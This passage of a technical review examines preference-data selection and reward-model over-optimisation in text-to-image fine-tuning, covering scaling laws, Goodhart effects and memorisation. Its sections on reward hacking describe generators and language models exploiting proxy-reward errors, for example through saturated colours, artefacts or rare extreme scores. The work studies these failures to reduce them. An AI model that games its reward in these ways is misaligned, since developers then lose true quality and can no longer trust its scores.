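Yang and colleagues also varied the number of selected pairs. The score rose as the set grew to 5,000 pairs, then fell. They attribute the poor results below 5,000 to overfitting on too few prompts and images, and the decline above it to less informative pairs. Both explanations are plausible, but quality changes along with size in this experiment, because each added pair has a lower selection score than those already in the set. Repetition changes too. With 1,000 updates of 128 pairs, the model would use each pair about 26 times in a set of 5,000 and 128 times in a set of 1,000. Comparing the best 5,000 pairs with 1,000 drawn at random from them would change the size while keeping the average quality about the same.

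Rating the prompts also reduced harmful output, which PickScore would not have shown. Yang and colleagues generated 200 pictures for each of three prompts, such as "a woman standing", and labelled the harmful ones by hand, mostly looking for nudity. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 raised the rate of harmful pictures by at least 30% on every prompt, whereas the FiFA model produced fewer of them than the original model. The extra data made the problem worse because it included many sexual prompts.

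### PickScore as filter and judge

PickScore was used both to select the pairs and to measure the results. If it overrates saturated colours, for example, pairs with large margins will often differ in saturation, and a generator trained on them may score well because its images are more saturated. This is less of a concern in the main experiment because human raters also preferred the resulting images. The HPSv2 score, which was not used to select the pairs, also rose by 0.69 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the selected pairs, compared with 0.11 with all of them.

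A second experiment by Yang and colleagues gave less reassuring results. They used HPSv2 to select 5,000 of the 645,000 pairs in HPSv2's training set and fine-tuned SDXL on them. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.41, compared with 0.13 for the full data. PickScore, which was not used for selection, fell by 0.04, while the full data raised it by 0.04. It also fell slightly on the other two test sets. These changes in PickScore are tiny, but apart from a gain in aesthetic score, the selected pairs showed an advantage only on the reward model used to select them. Human raters did not evaluate this model. Another run selected pairs with ImageReward, but ImageReward was also used to measure the result.

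The selection also depended on many labels outside the 5,000 pairs. The *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists 583,747 training examples, and *Pick-a-Pic* describes training PickScore on that collection. So FiFA reduces the number of pairs needed to train a generator, but someone still has to collect enough preferences to train the filter. A developer who can download a suitable reward model doesn't need to collect those preferences.

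### Getting more from the full dataset

Selection looks less necessary if the full-data run was held back by its loss. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, found that plain Diffusion-DPO stops improving as noisy data grow, and changed the loss to

$$-\log p + \alpha(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model in training currently gives to the labelled winner, and $\alpha$ is a new setting unrelated to FiFA's weight. The strength of a pair's push on the model changes from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$. Under the plain loss, a pair at $p = 0.1$, where the model strongly contradicts the label, pushes 1.8 times as hard as a pair at 0.5. With $\alpha = 8$ it pushes only 0.65 times as hard. Pairs that may be mislabelled thus lose influence, and no one has to remove them.

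Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on all of Pick-a-Pic v2. On its test prompts, the plain loss raised PickScore by 0.38 and the new one by 0.91. Yang and colleagues' gains were 0.37 with the full data and 0.82 with 5,000 pairs. The two teams' test prompts were not identical, but a two-line change to the loss, with the whole dataset, seems to have raised PickScore about as much as FiFA did by discarding 99.4% of the data. The new loss also raised the score on GenEval, which uses no preference model, from 42.3 to 49.9 out of 100, while the plain loss raised it to 43.0. The comparison slightly favours the new loss, since Li and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from ten values using prompts from the same test collections.

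Liu and colleagues give more direct evidence that discarded pairs are still useful. They first trained a model on the 176,999 pairs that all five scorers agreed on. The model then relabelled the remaining pairs and continued training on the labels it was confident about. These labels can differ by noise level, so one picture can be preferred for its layout and the other for its texture. After two rounds, ImageReward rose from 0.569 to 0.816, and MPS, a preference score that was not among the five scorers, rose from 13.04 to 13.51. Some of this gain may come from the additional training, but the large noisy part of the dataset evidently did no harm once relabelled.

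Other researchers also keep the doubtful pairs. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to soften the labels, so near-ties contribute almost nothing to the loss. *α-DPO* replaces the divergence behind the DPO loss with one less sensitive to wrong labels. When Yang and colleagues tried softened labels, FiFA still raised the reward faster than the other selections did.

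### A million newer pairs

Very large margins can also be a problem. Li and colleagues paired winning pictures with losers taken from *other* prompts, which made the right answer obvious. The model soon became overconfident and learned to reproduce the winners without learning finer distinctions. When they built a set of video pairs, they discarded those with the largest and smallest score differences. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the top tenth is valuable, because both pictures in a Pick-a-Pic pair come from the same prompt. It suggests that the best margin depends on how the pairs were made.

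Selection and a better loss cannot add images that the dataset lacks. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues call current stored datasets "too outdated" and ask for preferred images from newer models. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) name limited diversity as a weakness of such datasets. During training, they have the generator produce new examples of what to avoid.

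Li and colleagues built a dataset of a million image pairs, using recent generators and a different prompt for each pair. Vision-language models supplied most of the labels. Training on this data raised Stable Diffusion v1.5's PickScore from 20.89 to 22.19, but four-fifths of the gain came from a first stage of ordinary fine-tuning on the winning pictures. Preference training alone reached only 21.51. Much of the benefit to this old model therefore came from imitating better generators, and the labels mattered mainly for choosing which pictures to imitate.

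The dataset has five categories of 200,000 pairs, which allows a rough test of breadth. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on winning pictures from all five, then ran preference training on one category at a time or on all of them:

| Pairs used for preference training | Prompt-following (DPG-Bench) | Text accuracy | Correct human figures | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 0.589 | 77.5% | 0.80 |
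| Aesthetics | 86.9 | 0.567 | 82.3% | 0.79 |
| Match to the prompt | 88.6 | 0.668 | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| Composition | 86.4 | 0.619 | 81.8% | 0.80 |
| Human figures | 86.7 | 0.573 | 83.0% | 0.81 |
| Text rendering | 86.1 | 0.634 | 80.2% | 0.79 |
| All five | 87.7 | 0.700 | 85.3% | 0.83 |

Training on all five categories gave the best result on three of the four measures. This is consistent with a benefit from breadth, but the combined set was also five times as large. If every run used the same 2,000 updates of 512 pairs, training would use each pair about once in the combined set and five times in a single category. A run with 40,000 pairs from each category would separate the effect of breadth from that of size. The categories also overlap in their effects, since pairs about matching the prompt improved text accuracy more than pairs about text rendering did.

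## The data behind the reward model

Yang and colleagues could discard most of a preference dataset only because PickScore had already been trained on a large one. A reward model's training data matter because the generator inherits the reward model's errors, however many prompts developers use. In language models, training the reward model on more comparisons lets developers optimise further before quality falls, though each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. The evidence on images is more limited, but it suggests that image reward models almost always overlook certain faults, and that a few hundred well-chosen examples may correct this better than a large general collection.

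### Errors that all prompts share

Split a reward model's score into three parts:

$$r(x,c) = v(x,c) + s(x) + e(x,c)$$

Here $v$ is the picture's true quality, $s$ is an error that depends only on the picture, such as a bonus for saturated colours, and $e$ is an error that varies from prompt to prompt and averages to zero. Suppose training makes every picture a little more saturated. The average reward over $N$ prompts then changes by the average change in $v$, plus the change in $s$, plus the average of $N$ changes in $e$. The average change in $e$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the change in $s$ stays the same.

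In a hypothetical case, extra saturation lowers true quality by 0.01 and raises $s$ by 0.03 on every prompt, while $e$ changes at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 prompts, the average change in $e$ has a standard deviation of 0.028, so the average reward falls about one time in four, and training then does not increase saturation. With 50,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.0009, so the reward almost certainly rises by about 0.02 and the generator learns to add saturation. The larger prompt set averages out the changes in $e$ that might have hidden the flaw, but only a change to the reward model can remove $s$. This example fits the noisy pictures that ReFL produced after training on 1.5 million user prompts.

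### A gold model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters takes many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a language reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The prompts covered a broad range of written instructions, so any over-optimisation happened despite a varied prompt set.

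They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no training at all. In reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient method changes the model's weights. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold model's score, measured as a gain over the original model, followed

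$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method and each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so

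$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

The best-of-n score reaches its maximum at a distance of $a/2b$, though a caption in the paper mistakenly gives this as the maximum score. The gold score returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The coefficients below are invented.

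| Method | a | b | d at peak | KL at peak | Gold gain at peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

In the top row, the gain peaks at the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving $b$ doubles both the peak distance and the peak gain for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to $b$ in this example, since cutting it by a quarter raises the peak gain by 73%. A better reward model therefore lets the developer train for longer and gain more from each step.

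Gao and colleagues link $a$ and $b$ to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected gold gain is then a fixed share of the proxy's gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. This kind of error lowers $a$, but it never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence most of $b$, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

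Gao and colleagues also tried KL penalties of different weights. A heavier penalty stopped the language model sooner, but the gold score at any given distance from the original model was the same, so the penalty did no more than early stopping would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### How many comparisons

With a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, training on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. The coefficients followed a clean law in the proxy's size, but not in the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold, though they generally improved faster after it.

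One test compared new data with repeated data. Random guessing gives the proxy a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The repeated passes left the gold score unchanged, while the new comparisons raised it substantially, so the proxy was limited by too few examples rather than too few training steps.

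New labels might help most if people give them for the optimised model's current output. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply if developers split a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trained a new reward model before each one. If every stage had the same $a$ and $b$, and the distances simply added up, the total gain would be

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

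The extra term, $b\,d\log k$, offsets part of the loss from unfamiliar answers and moves the peak out by a factor of $k$. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect it to break down when the stages become very short.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing scaling law for data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on $M$ comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score best-of-n could reach with each. These peaks followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the growth is clearly slow, though its exact form is uncertain. Under the square-root law, going from 10,000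 to 100,000 comparisons raises the peak score as much as going from 100,000 to about 1.3 million. The fit held down to 600 comparisons, so the threshold near 2,000 was probably particular to Gao and colleagues' models.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can gain from comparisons chosen in advance:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold rewards, $K$ is the KL budget, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which only a share $p$ are relevant to the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more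 units of KL. That figure should not be applied directly to training runs. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same effect.

Neither experiment separates the size of the comparison data from its breadth. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt while increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so size and breadth grew together. A gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for human labellers. It makes none of their errors, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold and proxy models came from the same GPT-3 family and may have shared blind spots.

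### Direct preference methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump-shaped curve with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven weights on the KL term. As the models moved further from the original, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Repeated pairs cannot explain the decline, since the models had not yet seen any pair twice.

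Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the data do not favour either form.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the finite set of pairs, which leaves many of the model's probabilities undetermined. The DPO loss depends only on how the model's probabilities for the two members of each pair have changed relative to each other. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at first. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether the model gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and C 98%. In a toy experiment with a single preference, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences outside the data.

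The same argument applies to pictures, since any preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the pictures a generator could draw. More pairs rule out more bad solutions, but not all of them. In these experiments, smaller models over-optimised more than larger ones and relied more on a simple feature, the length of the summary.

### Rare but enormous errors

The fitted curves describe averages, which can hide a reward model that is almost always right but occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty offers no protection against this when the distribution of scores has a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the score grows.

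Suppose the original model exceeds a score $t$ with probability $q$, and the fine-tuned model does so with a larger probability $h$ but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence between them is then roughly $h\log(h/q)$, and raising the average reward by 5 takes $h = 5/t$. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, such as $q = 1/t^2$, the model can achieve this by scoring 1,000 on one output in 200, with a KL divergence of about 0.04. It can also do so by scoring a million on one output in 200,000, with a divergence of about 0.00008. The penalty then almost vanishes, although the other outputs are no better than before. With a light tail, such as $q = e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near 5 however extreme the score.

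Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and both meet some mild conditions. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. Saturated colours, for instance, probably raise the error and lower the quality.

Their tests of two language reward models mostly pointed to light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for that much KL. They tested no image reward models. A bounded reward, such as Lee and colleagues' score between 0 and 1, rules out the unlimited version of the problem, but not ordinary exploits such as the misspelt turtles. An accuracy test on a few thousand pairs would be unlikely to reveal a heavy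 tail, because a test set that small rarely includes one-in-a-million pictures.

### Labels per prompt and contrasting prompts

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of data size for images. When they halved the number of labelled pictures per templated prompt, which had been up to 60, their reward model became less accurate. The prompts stayed the same, so the drop came from having fewer pictures rather than a narrower range of subjects. But accuracy on labelled pictures is only a rough guide to how long a generator can train before the quality of its images falls.

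Lee and colleagues also got more out of each label by changing the text. For a picture marked as a good "red dog", they wrote wrong prompts such as "green dog" and trained the reward model to pick out the right one, with probability

$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities separate. They report that this helped with unseen pictures and prompts.

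*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to finished reward models. Its method, TextNorm, replaces a picture's score with the probability of its own prompt among contrasting prompts generated by a rule or a language model. If the picture scores nearly as well for "three dogs" as for "two dogs", the reward model doesn't clearly distinguish the two prompts, and the corrected reward is low. In one of the paper's examples, ImageReward gave a picture 0.377 for its prompt, "a deer and an orange", but 1.097 for "a deer". With $\tau = 1$ and the five prompts in the example, the corrected score is 0.20. Another picture, which scored highest for its own prompt, has a corrected score of 0.36.

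Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 550 prompts with 50 pictures each to test reward models. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt. The figures below show the chance that a matching picture scores higher than a non-matching one for the same prompt, so guessing would give 0.50. The last two columns average their results over 25 kinds of object.

| Reward model | Varied prompts | Two objects together | Counting | Counting to two | Counting to six |
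|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.60 | – | – |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| TextNorm | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

ImageReward is good at recognising two objects but no better than chance at recognising six. This weakness occurs across different kinds of object, so prompts that involve counting more kinds of object would not correct it.

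TextNorm removes errors that don't depend on the prompt, which a broad prompt set cannot do. If saturated colours add $s(x)$ to a picture's score whatever the prompt, every exponential in the formula is multiplied by $e^{s(x)/\tau}$, which then cancels. However, TextNorm also removes the score for real merits that don't depend on the prompt, such as sharpness or natural lighting.

That may explain the fine-tuning results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with TextNorm on 30 benchmark prompts, and three people compared its pictures with those from models tuned with ImageReward and PickScore. With a reward-weighted method, TextNorm's pictures won about twice as many comparisons as they lost on matching the prompt, and image quality was similar. With DDPO, a stronger optimiser, TextNorm's advantage in matching the prompt was larger, but image quality was worse. Kim and colleagues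 suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm on labels mostly about matching the prompt. Another possible reason is the cancellation, which leaves little reward for attractive pictures.

The tested version also combined ImageReward with PickScore, and much of the improvement seems to come from that. PickScore alone averaged 0.764 over the whole benchmark. Contrasting prompts raised the average to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Contrasting prompts chosen at random lowered it to 0.641, so poorly chosen prompts can be worse than none.

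### Which rewards cause which artefacts

In their reward-hacking study, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro separately with each of several rewards, using the same prompts. The faults therefore reflect differences between the rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | Over-saturated colours, showy backgrounds, less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether a detector finds the named objects | Plain scenes centred on the object, less variety and realism |
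| ORM | Whether a vision-language model sees a match to the prompt | Much the same as Grounding DINO |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Saturation remains, with steadier gains on other measures |

Scores on measures related to the training reward rose, while many others fell. In the HPS run, which lasted about 3,000 steps, the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. All four runs also produced structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Combining rewards didn't prevent these faults, because neither reward reliably penalised them.

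In their remedy, ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues ask a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability of "no" as an extra reward. They used an automatic search to reword the question until the answers fitted about 200 labelled pictures, and left the model's weights unchanged. The final wording mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

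On their 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures, ArtifactReward preferred the clean one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing model. They then repeated each training run with ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o scored the realism of the pictures on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge:

| Training reward | 1B model, reward alone | 1B model, with ArtifactReward | 7B model, reward alone | 7B model, with ArtifactReward |
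|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

HPS training made the larger model's pictures less realistic than before any fine-tuning, though their aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every run but lowered the aesthetic score in the runs that used HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour.

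These scores come from another vision-language model answering a similar question, and the two models may share biases, so a human comparison would be more convincing. ArtifactReward also ranked 39 of the 202 pairs wrongly, and longer training could exploit such errors.

### Size and coverage of image preference data

The number of comparisons does not predict how well these reward models spot artefacts. HPSv2's training set has nearly five times as many pairs as ImageReward's, yet HPS chose the clean picture only 53% of the time. The two models have different architectures, so this is weak evidence about how more data would affect either of them. ArtifactReward needed only about 200 labelled pictures because its underlying model had already learned a great deal about images and used the labels mainly to learn which faults to look for.

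Poor coverage in the training data is a likely reason for the blind spots. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. A reward model learns little about faults such as a third arm from comparisons between ordinary pictures. Developers could add such faults to the preference data by including pictures from generators they have already over-optimised, much as Gao and colleagues' staged training would collect new labels during training.

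Broader preference data could make a reward model more accurate without delaying over-optimisation in image generators. Lee, Kim and Hong and their colleagues did not compare generators trained against reward models that differed only in the breadth of their data. The language results make a delay plausible, but in those experiments breadth either grew along with dataset size or was not varied.

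## Known results on memorisation and training-set size

Few experiments on reward fine-tuning vary the number of prompts and hold everything else fixed. Researchers have run such experiments in three neighbouring fields, with very different results. Game-playing agents had to train on thousands of levels, and in one game over 100,000, before they did as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. Diffusion models copy their training data when pre-trained on small datasets, and the training time before copying starts grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. But one language model gained nothing from five million extra prompts, and another learned about as much from one maths problem as from 1,209. These results are easier to reconcile given what the model could already do and whether its reward was exact.

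### Levels in a video game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated from random seeds. The character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for collecting the coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, always for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two kinds of network, averaged over five runs.

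| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agent trained on unlimited levels played about two million of them, so an agent trained on 100 levels probably played each one about 20,000 times. Its moves could differ each time, just as an image generator produces a new image each time it gets the same prompt, but it still overfitted badly. Fresh samples therefore don't prevent a generalisation gap by themselves, which is a good reason to treat the number of prompts as the dataset size in online reward fine-tuning.

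The number of levels needed depends on the network as well as the game. The deeper network's gap was under two points with 4,000 levels, while the shallow one needed 16,000. In a maze game, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and closed only at about 128,000. With 500 CoinRun levels, weight decay, dropout and masking parts of the screen also improved results on unseen levels, and making the agent act more randomly helped most. Policy-gradient methods for diffusion models add noise at every denoising step, which may similarly reduce overfitting.

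In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of their Procgen benchmark. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, adding levels beyond some threshold also raised the score on the *training* levels. In the earlier paper, the training score on a harder version of CoinRun fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set forms a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help the agent on others. Black and colleagues offered a similar explanation for how their generator learned to draw a dolphin on a bike.

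Prompts resemble levels in these respects, but the thresholds for levels almost certainly don't apply to prompts. A CoinRun agent starts from random weights and has to learn what an obstacle looks like from its training levels. Stable Diffusion could already draw toasters and chairs before reward training, which is probably one reason training on 45 animal prompts generalised so well when training on 100 game levels did not.

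CoinRun's reward is also exact, because an agent either reaches the coin or doesn't. U − V is therefore zero, and closing the gap between training and unseen levels solves the whole problem. But the coin is always at the far right, so an agent could solve every level by running right and dodging obstacles, without learning anything about coins. More levels from the same program would not reveal this, just as a million prompts from one template would not reveal dependence on the template.

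### Copying small datasets

In pre-training, overfitting takes the form of copying. Suppose the training set holds pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the network receives a noisy picture $y$, made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to one of them. The lowest possible training loss comes from the estimate

$$f(y) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

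which is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how close each is to $y$. Towards the end of denoising, $\sigma$ is small and the closest picture has nearly all the weight, so the process ends on a training picture. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with classifiers, which can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. A diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly can only reproduce it. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a proof that overfitting and good generalisation can coexist only if the dataset grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

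Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, looked for the dataset size at which copying stops. They trained pairs of networks on sets of 1 to 100,000 small photographs of faces. The two networks in each pair shared no training pictures and generated from the same starting noise. With up to 100 pictures, each network reproduced faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training pictures but were partly distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble any picture in either training set.

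Developers could adapt this test to reward fine-tuning by splitting a prompt set in half, tuning one copy of the generator on each half, and comparing how each copy's pictures for unseen prompts have changed from the original generator's. Comparing the two copies' pictures directly would be less useful, because the copies start from the same weights and would be similar anyway. If the changes matched, the choice of prompts would no longer matter much. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that agreement rules out only errors that depend on the particular sample. Two generators that had both learned to over-saturate colours would also agree.

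The figure of 100,000 applies to learning faces from nothing. It doesn't tell us how many prompts a pre-trained generator needs.

### Training time before copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, added training time as a second variable. They trained a network of four million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 pixels square. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

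FID reached its best level after about 100,000 updates, regardless of training-set size. Copying began after roughly $300n$ updates for a set of $n$ pictures, or about 150,000 updates for 512 pictures and 2.5 million for 8,192. Between these two times, the model made good new pictures. If the same pattern holds for smaller sets, the two times would meet at about 330 pictures, and a model trained on fewer would start copying before its pictures were good.

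Larger training sets delay copying even when each picture is used equally often. At 512 pictures per update, $300n$ updates use each picture about 154,000 times whatever the value of $n$, so a delay proportional to $n$ could reflect a fixed limit on repetition. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set in every update, which meant that after a given number of updates each picture had been used equally often in small and large sets. Copying still started later in proportion to $n$. This is relevant to experiments such as the Lens sweep, where a larger prompt set also meant fewer uses of each prompt, although a result about copying pictures may not apply to prompts.

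They attribute this to networks learning smooth, general patterns before sharp, specific ones. In a simplified network that they could solve exactly, each part of the error shrinks as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time and $\lambda$ is the learning speed for that part. This speed does not depend on $n$ for the structure shared by all the pictures, but it is proportional to $1/n$ for the details that identify individual pictures, so learning those details takes time proportional to $n$.

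Doubling the width of the network roughly halved the time it took to reach each stage, first good pictures and then copying. Once the dataset is large enough for a given network, the network can't represent every picture individually and never copies them, however long it trains. These experiments used small networks of 1 to 16 million parameters and a basic optimiser. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two stages on artificial data with Adam, the more usual choice, but after far fewer updates.

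### Early stopping

These results make early stopping a good defence in pre-training. Marion and Wu argue that early stopping largely explains why big diffusion models rarely copy their training images, since with a large enough dataset no practical training run would last long enough for copying to begin. In their tests on small colour photographs, increasing the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 pictures delayed copying, slowed its spread and improved the best quality reached.

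It is hard to know when to stop training. In the same tests, FID was almost identical against training pictures and unseen ones, even as the model went from generating new pictures to copying training pictures. Both sets come from the same source, so a copy of a training picture is also statistically similar to the unseen pictures. The denoising loss on unseen pictures did reveal the change. Picture quality also dipped and then recovered. Marion and Wu could not explain the dip, and they did not see it on ImageNet. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) predicts a related stage in theory, in which a model fits its training set almost perfectly but generates neither good new pictures nor copies.

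Broad pre-training doesn't remove the problem for generators that continue to learn from stored pictures. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same overfitting in Stable Diffusion after fine-tuning on a subset of LAION. The results are therefore relevant to reward-weighted likelihood, anchor data and, less directly, DPO. Lee and colleagues used each of their 23,000 labelled pictures at most about 111 times, compared with 154,000 times in the experiments on faces. These counts aren't directly comparable, because Stable Diffusion is far larger and large models copy sooner. But the loss of realism that Lee and colleagues saw was probably not early copying, since the model was learning from its own pictures, some of which were poor.

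Online methods have no stored images to memorise, apart from any anchor data. Early stopping helps them mainly by limiting over-optimisation, and the right time to stop depends on the reward model's errors, as scaling laws for language models suggest. Adding prompts delays the generalisation gap but not over-optimisation.

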